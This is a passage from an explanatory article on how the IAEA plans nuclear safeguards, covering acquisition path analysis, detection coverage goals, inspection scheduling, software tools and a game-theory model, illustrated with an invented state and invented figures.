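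Kim and colleagues worked mainly from open sources, including publications, presentations and workshops on methods that the IAEA and its member states were still developing. They describe their paper as a snapshot of unfinished work. Their criticism therefore applies to the methods proposed at the time. The IAEA has since changed its procedure, but it is still difficult to predict how long a state would take to complete a path.

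The ten weapons programmes that Grape and colleagues compared help explain why prediction is hard. Several relied on foreign technology, so the time each took is a poor guide to how long it would have needed alone. The length of Iraq's programme partly reflects an air raid. Sweden gave up before it had a weapon, so it provides no completion time. An average from such cases would mix the effects of technical difficulty with those of foreign help, political decisions and interruptions.

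Kim and colleagues warn that poor estimates could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. If the group overestimates a path's length, the IAEA may look for that path too seldom, and if it underestimates the length, inspectors and analysts may spend too much time on the path. Renda and colleagues also raise the risk of discrimination, because the IAEA can treat states alike only if it assesses their technical capabilities objectively. An error that varied between states would lead to unequal treatment even if every group followed the same rules.

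Besides a sounder test of plausibility, Renda and colleagues proposed three changes that bear directly on time:

- **Intrinsic difficulty.** The analysis should formally consider how hard a step is in itself. This would help to separate the difficulty of the technology from the ability of the state.
- **Uncertain information.** The group should assess how uncertain its information about the state is.
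- **Omitted factors.** The IAEA should issue guidance on state-specific factors that the analysis leaves out but that may affect completion times.

The example of State X shows why a margin of error would be useful. Path A, estimated at 34 months, would become near-term if it took 10 months less, an error of 29%. Path B, estimated at 49 months, would become long-term if it took 11 months more, an error of 22%. Path C, estimated at 79 months, would become medium-term if it took a little over 19 months less, an error of 24%. All three classifications are therefore secure if the estimates are accurate to within 20%, but none is if they could be wrong by 30%. Readers cannot tell which is the case from single figures alone.

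The proposal on omitted factors is harder to carry out. The IAEA's closed list of six state-specific factors omits the money a government would spend on a project and the priority it would give it, though both could affect how quickly the project finished. Two states with the same industry might take very different times if only one assigned its best engineers. To include this, the group would have to judge how determined a government might be, and the IAEA deliberately keeps judgements about intention out of the analysis. Assuming a similar level of effort in every state avoids those judgements, but the estimate then describes what a state could do with that effort and may be a poor forecast of what it would do.

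### Consistency and accuracy

The IAEA has responded to inconsistent estimates mainly by standardising how they are made. Groups now use the same model facility, list of inputs and software. The IAEA reports that the results are "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a similar proposal from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had set out to quantify a state's ability to establish and secretly operate an undeclared facility of a given type.

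A reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Statisticians divide the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Variance measures how much the estimates differ from one another, and bias is the difference between their average and the true value. A rule that makes every group give the same answer removes the variance but can leave or introduce bias.

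Suppose a state would need 40 months to prepare a certain plant. Three groups working without a standard method estimate 28, 40 and 52 months. Their average is correct, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 96, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9.8 months. The IAEA then introduces a standard method, and all three groups estimate 30 months. The variance falls to zero, but each estimate is now 10 months too short, so the estimates are slightly less accurate than before. The standard method would have improved accuracy if it had given a figure within about 9.8 months of the true time.

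The estimates should become somewhat more accurate. Experts from 13 states probably know more between them than a single evaluation group, and pooling their views should cancel some individual mistakes. A fixed list of inputs also makes it harder for a state's reputation to influence the estimate. Without one, a group that distrusts a government might unconsciously credit it with more technical skill than the evidence supports. In its 2024 report, the IAEA says it enhanced its path analysis software partly to improve accuracy. Software can prevent arithmetic errors and keep groups from skipping parts of the method, but it cannot correct a standard time that is wrong.

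Standardisation also changes how the remaining errors are distributed. When groups work separately, one may overestimate the time a path would take and another may underestimate it. With a shared model, a mistake affects every state whose paths depend on the mistaken figure. A shared error is fairer because it doesn't single out any state, and the IAEA can correct it everywhere by changing that one figure. Until someone discovers the mistake, however, the IAEA will misjudge the same kind of path in many countries.

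The best test of accuracy would be to apply the method to past programmes, using only information that analysts had or could have had at the time, and compare the estimates with what happened. The IAEA does not describe such a test in its 2024 or 2025 account of the method, and gives no margin of error. There have been few past programmes, and several received foreign help, which would limit what such a test could show. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) uses several invented states, with different levels of capability, to illustrate how the IAEA might plan its search for undeclared facilities. Such cases can show whether two groups applying the same method reach the same answer, but not whether that answer is right, because an invented state has no real completion time.

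On the public evidence, the standard times have made estimates more consistent, but nobody has shown that the estimates are more accurate. Consistency is still useful because it lets the IAEA explain why two states received different path lengths and trace the difference to their industries. Kim and colleagues called the replacement of human judgement by algorithms a contentious issue that needed an evidence-based assessment, and the same could be said of standard times.

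### Reference models and fuel cycle simulators

Better technical information about each step can also improve the groups' estimates. The IAEA asked for reference materials to help assess whether a state could complete the steps on a path. Since 2019, Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has written such documents for a plutonium path that runs from uranium mining to reactor operation. *Introducing a Digitized IAEA Acquisition Path Analyses* (Koudelka, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to turn these documents into a digital model in which an inspector can view the whole path.

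This model's immediate use is to help IAEA staff understand what a step involves, and so which inputs a state would need and which it lacks. That gives them a better basis for estimating preparation time than the step's name alone, but the model does not replace the IAEA's time estimates. The documents that Koudelka and colleagues describe cover a plutonium path, so they would not help with the enrichment plant on State X's Path C.

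Koudelka and colleagues expect the model to lead to "digital twins", detailed computer models that reproduce the behaviour of a physical process. A digital twin could show an analyst how changing an assumption about a facility affects its output. That would help most with declared facilities, because inspectors can compare the model with the real plant, which they couldn't do for an undeclared one.

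Fuel cycle simulators calculate how material moves through a system of facilities. One example is Cyclus, which Mummah used to generate lists of paths. Bahran, Wilson and colleagues write in *Acquisition Pathway Analysis using Fuel Cycle Simulators* that these programs can model the flow through a single facility, along one path, or through a set of facilities resembling an entire state's. The simulators can also represent change over time, such as a facility that opens, closes or gradually increases its output.

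To estimate how long a path would take, the analyst gives each facility a start date and a capacity. The program then advances in short intervals, perhaps a month at a time. For each interval, it calculates how much material every facility has received, how much it can process and how much it passes on. The path is complete once the final stock reaches one significant quantity.

A simulation can reveal overlaps that a simple sum of step times leaves out. The estimate of 49 months for Path B assumes that State X makes no targets until both preparations are complete. Suppose that 15 of the 19 months of processing go to making and irradiating targets, and the remaining 4 to reprocessing them. State X finishes preparing for target manufacture in month 12, so it could have all the targets irradiated by month 27. The reprocessing plant would be ready in month 30, so Path B would end in month 34,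 making it as short as Path A. The same invented step times can therefore give Path B a length of 34, 49 or 61 months, depending only on the order of the work.

The simulator calculates the consequences of the analyst's assumptions more thoroughly than a table can, but the analyst still has to supply those assumptions. A declared reactor's capacity and operating schedule come from verified information, but an undeclared plant's start date is an estimate of how long the state would need to prepare. That preparation takes up most of the time on all three of State X's paths.

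## Turning paths into detection targets and inspections

To turn a list of paths and path lengths into a year's work plan for inspectors, the state evaluation group has to decide how likely the IAEA should be to detect each path, which steps to look for, and how many visits and how much analysis that would take. In 2019 the IAEA started a project to make these decisions more consistent across states. It completed the project in 2023 and finalised the resulting procedure in 2024.

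Under the procedure in its August 2025 report, the IAEA still moves from technical objectives to measures to the annual plan, and it uses path coverage goals and performance targets to decide how much effort each step needs. It has so far used this procedure only for states with an additional protocol and the broader conclusion, so the example below assumes that State X has both.

### Path coverage goals

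A path coverage goal is the level of detection that the IAEA sets for a whole path, based on the path's length and the kinds of step involved. The goals are highest for short paths on which a state would divert sensitive material, such as unirradiated plutonium or high enriched uranium, or misuse a sensitive process, such as enrichment or reprocessing.

The principle long predates the procedure. The standard text of comprehensive safeguards agreements calls for the IAEA to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which a state could readily make weapons, and to minimize its verification of other material as long as this does not hamper its work. Coverage goals turn that instruction into a graded scale.

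The goals also depend on the state's agreement and the IAEA's safeguards conclusion. The whole Department of Safeguards uses the same goals, so individual groups do not set their own. Two states with the same industry, agreement and conclusion should therefore have the same goals. The IAEA says this allows it to differentiate between states "without discrimination".

Outsiders cannot check that claim in detail, because the IAEA does not publish the goals or explain how it weighs length against sensitivity. They cannot tell, for example, whether a four-year path that starts with separated plutonium has a higher goal than an 18-month path that starts with natural uranium.

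State X has no separated plutonium or high enriched uranium to divert and no declared enrichment or reprocessing plant to misuse, so none of its paths would have the highest goals. Paths A and B are medium-term, but only Path A starts with material that already contains plutonium. Path C is long-term. Suppose the coverage goals are 0.90 for Path A, 0.80 for Path B and 0.70 for Path C. These figures and all the detection chances that follow are invented.

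An error in a path length can now change how much work inspectors do. If the group revised its estimate for Path C from 79 months to 59, the path would become medium-term and its goal might rise to 0.80. Inspectors would then have more to do in State X even though nothing there had changed.

### A technical objective for each step

The group turns every distinct step into a technical objective, as the IAEA illustrated in 2014 with a path like State X's Path B. Each technical objective serves one of the three generic objectives.

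State X's three paths give six technical objectives. The last column of the table below lists the chance that the IAEA would detect each step under State X's existing inspection plan.

| Step to detect | Generic objective | Paths | Detection chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of spent fuel | Diversion of declared material | A | 0.9 |
| Diversion of uranium | Diversion of declared material | B, C | 0.5 |
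| Misuse of the research reactor | Undeclared production at declared places | B | 0.5 |
| Target manufacture | Undeclared activities elsewhere | B | 0.2 |
| Reprocessing | Undeclared activities elsewhere | A, B | 0.2 |
| Enrichment | Undeclared activities elsewhere | C | 0.2 |

A technical objective specifies what the IAEA should detect, but not how. If a new sensor does the same job as an inspector's visit, the IAEA can use the sensor instead and keep the objective. The old Safeguards Criteria listed only activities, so inspectors had no comparable way to judge whether a substitute was good enough.

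### From priorities to performance targets

No inspectorate can pursue every objective with full effort. In its 2014 report the IAEA planned to give each objective a priority, which would determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors used the related measures. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the priority depended on:

- the state's technical ability to acquire material by the path in question;
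- the stage of the fuel cycle, with preference for material from which a state could readily make weapons;
- the IAEA's ability to address the objective effectively;
- the number of paths that the objective covers.

These considerations can conflict. In State X, there are reasons to give undeclared reprocessing a high priority, since it occurs on two paths and would yield plutonium, but the IAEA would not know where to look for the plant, which is a reason to rank it lower. The 2014 report gives no weights for resolving such conflicts, so two groups could reasonably rank the same objectives differently.

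A ranking also cannot show how much attention is enough, even if it shows that the diversion of spent fuel deserves more than the manufacture of targets. A performance target addresses this by setting a level of detection for the objective. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* argues that the IAEA needs such targets both to decide how often and how intensively to apply its measures and to evaluate afterwards whether they were effective.

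The IAEA was already using the term before the revision. *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* (2016), by IAEA staff members Renis, Radecki and Morizot, uses a case study to show how the agency plans safeguards for a state with a comprehensive agreement. In their account, the group prioritises its technical objectives and then selects measures, while performance targets define the verification goals that the resulting activities must meet.

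Under the revised procedure, the group sets those targets so that together they meet the coverage goal of every path. Internal instructions also require it to consider whether effective measures exist for an objective and how efficiently inspectors could use them. The group can therefore set higher targets for steps that are cheaper or easier to detect and lower targets for others, provided that the path as a whole reaches its goal.

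### Combining detection chances along a path

To know whether a set of targets meets a path's goal, the group needs a way to combine them. Published research on path analysis offers a simple rule. A path goes unnoticed only if the IAEA misses every step, so if detections are independent of one another, the non-detection probability of the path is the product of the non-detection probabilities of its steps. For steps with detection chances *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

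coverage = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *d*ₙ).

The IAEA has not published its own formula and may combine the targets differently. For State X, the product rule gives these results:

| Path | Chance that every step goes unnoticed | Coverage | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

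Path B has a higher overall chance of detection than any of its individual steps, because State X would have to get through all four unnoticed. None of those steps has a detection chance above 0.5. Path C has only two steps and falls short of its detection target.

The group now looks for a change that would raise Path C to 0.70. Suppose each target can take only one of the three levels in the old Criteria (20%, 50% and 90%). The table compares four possible changes with the existing plan.

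| Change to the targets | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Reprocessing from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Enrichment from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Uranium diversion from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Uranium diversion to 0.9, reactor misuse from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Reprocessing and uranium diversion each occur on two paths, so the 2014 criterion, which counts paths, would favour them equally. But only Path C falls short of its goal, and detecting reprocessing more reliably would not improve detection on that path. The group can see this only if it compares each path with its own goal.

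Either of the other single changes would be enough. Raising the target for enrichment to 0.5 would bring Path C just above its goal, but the IAEA would have to become much better at finding a plant whose location it does not know. Raising the target for uranium diversion would mean doing more at a plant that inspectors already visit. Because Paths B and C share this step, Path B would also rise to 0.97, far above its goal.

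That surplus allows the group to save effort elsewhere. It could lower the target for reactor misuse to 0.2 and still have coverage of 0.95 on Path B. If inspectors stopped checking the research reactor for misuse altogether, coverage would still be 0.94, but they would be neglecting one of the three generic objectives at that reactor, and the coverage of Path B would depend heavily on the estimate for a single step.

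### When detections are not independent

The product rule assumes that missing one step does not make the IAEA more likely to miss another. This is plausible when one detection depends on measurements at the conversion plant and the other on satellite images of a distant site. It is less plausible when both depend on the same analysts, or on access that the state could restrict everywhere at once.

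For a path with two steps, the exact formula is

coverage = *d*₁ + *d*₂ − P(both),

where P(both) is the chance that the IAEA detects both steps. On Path C under the existing plan, independence makes P(both) equal to 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10, and coverage is 0.60. If the detections are fully dependent, the IAEA notices the enrichment plant only in cases where it also notices the missing uranium. P(both) is then 0.20, and coverage falls to 0.50. Looking for the plant has added nothing.

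Path B is much more sensitive to this assumption than Path A. With full dependence, a path's coverage is only as high as its best single detection chance, so Path B's coverage falls from 0.84 to 0.50, well below its goal. Path A's falls only from 0.92 to 0.90 because nearly all of it comes from the spent fuel. Meeting a path's goal through several modest detection chances is therefore less secure than meeting it through a single strong one.

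This strengthens the case for raising the target for uranium diversion. With that target at 0.9, Paths B and C each have coverage of at least 0.90, whatever the dependence between steps. But the gain applies only to paths that begin with declared uranium. Suppose State X could also import uranium without reporting it, and the IAEA had a 0.2 chance of detecting this. A path from undeclared import to undeclared enrichment would have coverage of only 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36, however often inspectors visited the conversion plant. Because some paths contain only undeclared steps, the IAEA has to keep working to detect those steps.

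The product rule can also underestimate coverage. It treats each detection as a separate success or failure, whereas the group evaluates everything it knows about a state together. A small discrepancy in State X's uranium accounts or an unusual equipment purchase might not count as a detection on its own, but someone who saw both might start asking about enrichment. The product rule leaves out this benefit of combining weak evidence, which is one of the main reasons for having a single group evaluate the whole state.

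### Choosing the measures

Once it has the targets, the group selects measures from those the state's agreements allow. In 2014 the IAEA gave examples of measures for a path that begins with spent fuel. The measures for each step depend on whether it takes place at a declared facility.

Measures to detect the diversion of declared material include inspections and nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the state's records with what they count and measure. Measures to detect the misuse of a declared facility include inspections and design information verification, in which inspectors check that the plant's layout and equipment match the state's description. In State X, accountancy would cover the spent fuel and the uranium at the conversion plant, and design information verification would help show whether the research reactor could irradiate undeclared targets.

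For steps at undeclared sites, the examples are open-source evaluation and complementary access, which is the wider access that an additional protocol gives inspectors. The IAEA adds in its 2025 report that staff do much of the work on undeclared steps at its headquarters and regional offices, where they collect, validate and analyse information about the state. When necessary, the group also plans headquarters work to look specifically for signs of undeclared enrichment, reprocessing or other sensitive technologies.

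State X's six objectives therefore divide into three that inspectors can pursue mainly at known facilities and three that rely more on analysis. Detection chances are harder to estimate for the second group. An inspector can calculate the chance of finding a missing item from the sample size, but there is no equivalent calculation for noticing a plant that may not exist. Researchers have proposed methods for estimating such chances, but these methods depend much more on expert judgement.

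In a state without an additional protocol, the group has fewer measures to meet the same objectives. It can use the comprehensive agreement's provisions and the information available to the IAEA, and it can ask the state for clarification. If the information the state provides is inadequate, the agreement allows a special inspection.

The 2014 report recommends listing more than one measure for each objective where possible, so that the group can compare their costs and switch between them. For example, inspectors could visit a store of nuclear material, or equipment there could send its data to headquarters. The IAEA has used remote transmission since 1999, and by the end of 2013 it had 278 surveillance and radiation systems sending data from 123 facilities in 22 states. It has since approved routine remote transmission at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Remote data can replace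 some visits, but the IAEA has to install and maintain the equipment, and staff at headquarters have more to review.

### How often and how thoroughly

The IAEA describes its fieldwork by frequency and intensity. Frequency is the number of inspections a year at a facility, and intensity is how much inspectors do on each one. A performance target does not determine either, because inspectors can reach the same level of detection with many light inspections or a few thorough ones.

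Suppose the group raises the detection target for uranium diversion to 0.9, and one inspection at the conversion plant has a 0.5 chance of revealing uranium that is already missing. If the inspections are independent, *n* of them have a combined chance of 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Three inspections give about 0.88, so the group needs four, which give 0.94. If inspectors measured more items and raised the chance on each visit to 0.7, two visits would give 0.91. The better choice depends on whether travel or measurement costs more.

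The inspections also have to take place before the State could finish processing the diverted material. On Path C, State X would need 13 months to process the uranium after diverting it, so four inspections could be about three months apart. On Path A, processing takes only 4 months, so four similar inspections of the spent fuel would have to take place about once a month. Two objectives with the same detection target can therefore require very different schedules, which is one reason to use cameras and seals between visits to a reactor.

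Coverage figures do not show this difference in timing. Path A has the highest coverage under State X's existing plan, at 0.92, but nearly all of it comes from the chance of detecting the diversion of spent fuel, which State X could leave until the last four months. The chance of an earlier detection is at most 0.2. If detection is meant to give other governments time to respond, Path A's coverage may offer less protection than it appears to.

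After setting provisional frequencies, the group looks for ways to reduce them. According to the IAEA, one inspection can serve several technical objectives, and the group considers how close together facilities are and how they are related. If State X's research reactor stood next to its conversion plant, a team could check both on one trip. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. For some types of facility, agreements permit much more inspection effort than the IAEA needs.

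Random selection also helps inspectors cover more locations with limited effort. Suppose there are two similar stores of nuclear material but only enough staff to inspect one. If inspectors always go to the same store, a diversion at the other goes unnoticed. If they choose at random and an inspection has a detection chance of 0.9, the chance is 0.45 at each store. Random timing has a similar advantage, because no part of the year is predictably free of inspections. The IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities by the end of 2013, and in 2025 it called better randomisation schemes and advanced technologies key to effective and efficient safeguards.

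### Pathfinder and the Los Alamos prototype

Midway through the project, the IAEA was still having difficulty turning performance targets into a number of visits. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) lists the abilities for which the agency wanted outside help, such as money, expertise or research. Staff began with about 140 candidates and marked 15 as top priorities. One was the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of verification from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities. Another was the ability to evaluate and document how effective safeguards were for a state as a whole.

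State evaluation groups now use software called Pathfinder to analyse acquisition paths and apply the IAEA's coverage goals in a standard way (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026, *PATHFINDER*). To meet those goals, they also use it to assign performance targets to the technical objectives. Pathfinder then provides the minimum frequencies and intensities of the measures needed to meet each target.

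A group can therefore use Pathfinder to turn the list of paths into an outline of the inspection schedule. The output is a minimum, so the group can add activities it considers necessary. Every group works with the same goals and calculations, which should remove many of the differences that arose when groups ranked objectives by judgement. Each group still has to assess the state's capabilities.

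An earlier program had tested parts of this idea. Miller, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) presented the prototype, built at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT) for Integration of Multi-source Data*. APAT represents the fuel cycle as a directed graph based on the IAEA's Physical Model. Analysts can attach information from state evaluation to the graph, and the program evaluates and ranks the plausible paths and provides tools for planning verification. Miller and colleagues wanted to allocate resources better and make assessments more consistent and transparent.

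APAT helps prioritize effort by ranking a state's paths using information about that state. Pathfinder instead applies goals common to all states, which makes it easier to compare the plans for two of them. Kory Sylvester worked on APAT at Los Alamos and later co-wrote the Pathfinder paper at the IAEA, and another of that paper's authors works at Los Alamos. This suggests some continuity between the tools, but it does not establish that Pathfinder reuses APAT's design.

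### Review and the annual plan

Several levels of senior management in the Department of Safeguards and a departmental committee review the finished state-level approach, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. Reviewers who see the plans for many states are well placed to notice when two groups have treated similar cases differently.

The IAEA also consults the national or regional authority responsible for safeguards, especially about work in the field, and they agree on practical arrangements in advance. For example, State X's authority might explain when the conversion plant closes for maintenance or whether remote equipment would work there. The state-level approach remains an internal IAEA document.

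Inspectors follow up anomalies and inconsistencies as they arise, so a year's work can exceed the annual implementation plan. When the IAEA evaluates the results, it considers three questions it set out in 2014: whether the planned activities suited the technical objectives, whether staff carried them all out, and whether they did so well enough to reach the planned level of detection.

These questions separate different kinds of failure. If inspectors made only three of four planned visits to State X's conversion plant, the chance of detecting a diversion would be about 0.88, just short of the target of 0.9. If they made all four but could measure only half the items on each visit, the chance would also be lower than planned, but an inspectorate that counted only completed activities would miss the shortfall.

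### Results of the revision

By the end of 2023, the IAEA had used the refined method to develop or update state-level approaches for 30 states. Between July 2024 and June 2025, it wrote new approaches for three states and updated those of another 12, bringing the total to 45. All 45 have the broader conclusion. Since 75 states received that conclusion for 2025, the IAEA had covered about three-fifths of the group for which it designed the method.

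The total is much smaller than the number of existing state-level approaches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, earlier counted 132 states with such an approach. Of these, 67 had the broader conclusion, 37 had an additional protocol without it, 27 had only a comprehensive agreement, and one was a nuclear-weapon state. Most states with a state-level approach therefore still had one that the IAEA had written using an older method.

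The revision has had little effect on the amount of work in the field. The IAEA reports that the expected average number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell for almost all the states. In a few states, inspectors had to do slightly more to meet the performance targets. The focus of the work within states shifted, though the IAEA does not describe how.

The small change may mean that the older plans already distributed inspections sensibly. But the IAEA says the revised plans had to stay within the department's existing resource requirements. If the IAEA chose coverage goals with those limits in mind, the total would have changed little regardless of how good the older plans were. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these explanations without seeing the goals. The number of activities is also a crude measure, because a state could receive the same number of inspections while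 inspectors did more on each one or visited different facilities.

The IAEA held informal consultations with 25 members of its Board of Governors and representatives of other interested states to explain the procedure and hear objections.

The IAEA is now adapting the method for states with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion, and for states with only a comprehensive agreement. Under the 2014 plans, activities based on the Safeguards Criteria were to remain the main way of meeting technical objectives at declared facilities in these states, with some flexibility in how inspectors carried them out.

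## Ranking paths with a network model and game theory

The IAEA does not publish its path coverage goals, so outsiders cannot trace how it gets from a path to a level of detection. They can trace that step in a method that Clemens Listner, Morton Canty, Irmgard Niemeyer, Arnold Rezniczek and Gotthard Stein developed, largely at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. The German government paid for the work under its joint programme with the IAEA on improving safeguards.

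Listner, Canty and colleagues presented the method at the IAEA's 2014 safeguards symposium in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They offered it as an alternative to ranking paths by expert discussion, which they called "reasoning-with-words". A longer account, *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified*, appeared in 2015 in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, the journal of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society.

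### From grades to a ranking

The method uses the same kind of graph as the one for State X, and a program finds every path through it. Analysts start from a general graph and adapt it to the state. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, they delete the edges for misusing one, but they keep undeclared enrichment in every state's graph. The IAEA can leave out an undeclared step that it considers beyond the state's abilities, whereas the Jülich analysts keep the step and give it poor grades.

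Experts grade each step on technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The three scales come from the Generation IV International Forum, which coordinates research on new reactor designs and assesses how well they resist use for weapons. At this stage the experts ignore inspections and consider only the technical effort.

The mean of the three grades is the step's weight, *w*. Adding the weights along path *i* gives its attractiveness sum, *l*ᵢ. Despite the name, a lower sum means a more attractive path. The state's gain from completing path *i* is

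*d*ᵢ = *l*₁ / *l*ᵢ,

where *l*₁ is the smallest sum in the state. The most attractive path therefore always has a gain of 1, and a path with twice its sum has a gain of 0.5.

Suppose the experts' grades for State X give a weight of 1 to each diversion, to target manufacture and to misuse of the research reactor, a weight of 2 to reprocessing, and a weight of 3 to enrichment. Like all figures for State X, these are invented.

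| Path | Weights of its steps | Attractiveness sum | Gain | Path length in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spent fuel, reprocessing | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 34 |
| C: uranium, enrichment | 1 + 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 79 |
| B: targets, irradiation, reprocessing | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 49 |

Ranking the paths by the sum of their weights gives the order A, C, B, whereas ranking them by path length gives A, B, C. Path B comes last by summed weight because it has four steps, and each adds to the sum. A sum of weights also cannot represent the overlap between path B's two preparations.

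### The inspection game

Listner and colleagues use game theory to work out how much detection each path needs, which a ranking does not show. They treat safeguards as a game between two players, the state and the IAEA. The state can comply with its agreement or follow any one of the paths, and the IAEA chooses a combination of technical objectives. Neither knows the other's choice in advance, and chance affects whether the IAEA raises an alarm.

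The IAEA can make two kinds of error. It may raise an alarm about a state that is complying, with probability *α*, or miss a violation, with probability *β*. For a path, *β* is the non-detection probability, which comes from the product rule. The players receive these payoffs, with the state's first in each cell:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, 0 | −*f*, −*e* |
| State follows path *i* | *d*ᵢ, −*c* | −*b*, −*a* |

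The state gains *d*ᵢ if it completes the path unnoticed, loses *b* if the IAEA catches it, and loses *f* if it suffers a false alarm. The IAEA loses *c* from an undetected violation, *a* from a detected one and *e* from a false alarm. Analysts can choose any values that keep the order of preference, with *b* > *f* and *c* > *a* > *e*. The IAEA prefers a false alarm to catching a real violation because a real violation means the state has broken its agreement.

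If the state follows a path with gain *d*, its expected payoff is

*dβ* − *b*(1 − *β*).

The first term is the gain from success multiplied by the chance of going unnoticed, and the second is the loss from detection multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the state complies, its expected payoff is −*fα*. The IAEA's expected payoff is −*cβ* − *a*(1 − *β*) if the state violates and −*eα* if it complies.

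Without false alarms, complying yields exactly 0, so the state does better to comply whenever *dβ* is less than *b*(1 − *β*). Rearranging gives the condition

*β* < *b* / (*d* + *b*),

which means that the chance of detection must exceed *d* / (*d* + *b*). A more attractive path needs more detection, and so does a state that loses less from being caught.

False alarms raise the required detection probability because they make compliance less rewarding. The condition becomes *β* < (*b* − *fα*) / (*d* + *b*). With *b* = 1, *f* = 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the required detection probability on Path A rises from 50% to 52.5%.

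### How much detection State X's paths need

The table below gives the break-even detection chance for each of State X's paths at three values of *b*, assuming no false alarms. The last column gives the coverage under the existing inspection plan, assuming detections are independent.

| Path | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1/9 | Existing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
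| B | 37.5% | 54.5% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| C | 42.9% | 60.0% | 87.1% | 60.0% |

If State X would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding on Path A, the existing plan is more than adequate. If it would lose half as much, Path C is exactly at break-even. If it would lose one ninth as much, Path C falls far short of break-even and Path B falls short by less than half a percentage point. The group would have to plan quite different amounts of work depending on *b*, although State X's industry and the inspections are the same in all three columns.

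The value of one ninth comes from the INMM paper. The IAEA has previously considered a 90% chance of detection sufficient at the facilities most useful for a weapons programme. The researchers apply that figure to the most attractive path, where *d* is 1, and solve 1 / (1 + *b*) = 0.9 for *b*. They can then calculate a target for every other path from its gain.

This ties the model to a standard that inspectors already know, but it takes the 90% as given, so the game cannot be used to justify that level. It also implies that a government would lose only a ninth as much from exposure as it would gain from success. That assumption is cautious because it describes a state that is hard to deter, but it is not based on evidence about how much a government would lose from exposure.

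The example in the previous section used coverage goals of 90% for Path A, 80% for Path B and 70% for Path C, following the order of path lengths. With *b* at one ninth, the Jülich targets are 90%, 84% and 87%. An evaluation group using them would have to do much more about Path C, even though that path takes State X more than six years. Either of the earlier plans that raised the detection of uranium diversion to 0.9 would be enough.

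### Equilibrium and effectiveness

The break-even formula works for one path at a time. When the IAEA cannot pursue every objective at once, its choice affects all the paths together, so the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. A strategy can include choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

Suppose inspectors can check either the spent fuel or the uranium in a given year. They have a 0.9 chance of detecting a diversion if they check the material it comes from, and no chance otherwise. State X's other detection probabilities are unchanged, *b* is 1, and there are no false alarms.

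If the inspectors always check the spent fuel, State X can follow Path C with a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.4. If they always check the uranium, it can follow Path A, for an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Neither plan deters State X once it can predict what the inspectors will check.

If the inspectors choose at random, checking the spent fuel with probability *p*, path A goes unnoticed with probability 0.8(1 − 0.9*p*). This is below the path's break-even level if *p* is above 42%. Path C goes unnoticed with probability 0.8(0.1 + 0.9*p*), which is below its break-even level if *p* is below 68%. Path B has coverage of at least 68% whichever check the inspectors make, well above the 37.5% it needs.

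Any *p* between 42% and 68% therefore makes compliance State X's best choice. The IAEA cannot improve on its payoff of 0, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The model also shows how often to visit each place when the paths that begin there differ in attractiveness. State X must not learn the year's choice before it acts.

The researchers measure effectiveness by the IAEA's expected payoff at equilibrium, *H*\*, after setting *c* to 1:

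*E* = 100% + *H*\*.

An effectiveness of 100% means that the state complies and there is practically no chance of a false alarm. At 0%, the state violates its agreement and the IAEA has no chance of detecting the violation. In the example, effectiveness is 100%.

If *b* falls to 0.5, no random choice of inspections deters State X from both Path A and Path C, because deterring Path A would require checking the spent fuel in more than 65% of years and deterring Path C would require doing so in fewer than 44%. At the new equilibrium, State X chooses between the two paths with equal probability and goes unnoticed 44% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, *H*\* is −0.44 − 0.5 × 0.56, or −0.72, so effectiveness is 28%. With *a* = 0.1, the same behaviour by both players would give an effectiveness of 50%, so scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same payoffs.

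For a full fuel cycle, a program finds the equilibrium with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard procedure for two-player games. Analysts can also estimate the cost of each technical objective and find the cheapest combination that reaches a given effectiveness. They set a spending limit, calculate the equilibrium, then raise the limit and repeat. The result includes any random selection the IAEA should make.

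### Four ways to estimate detection of undeclared facilities

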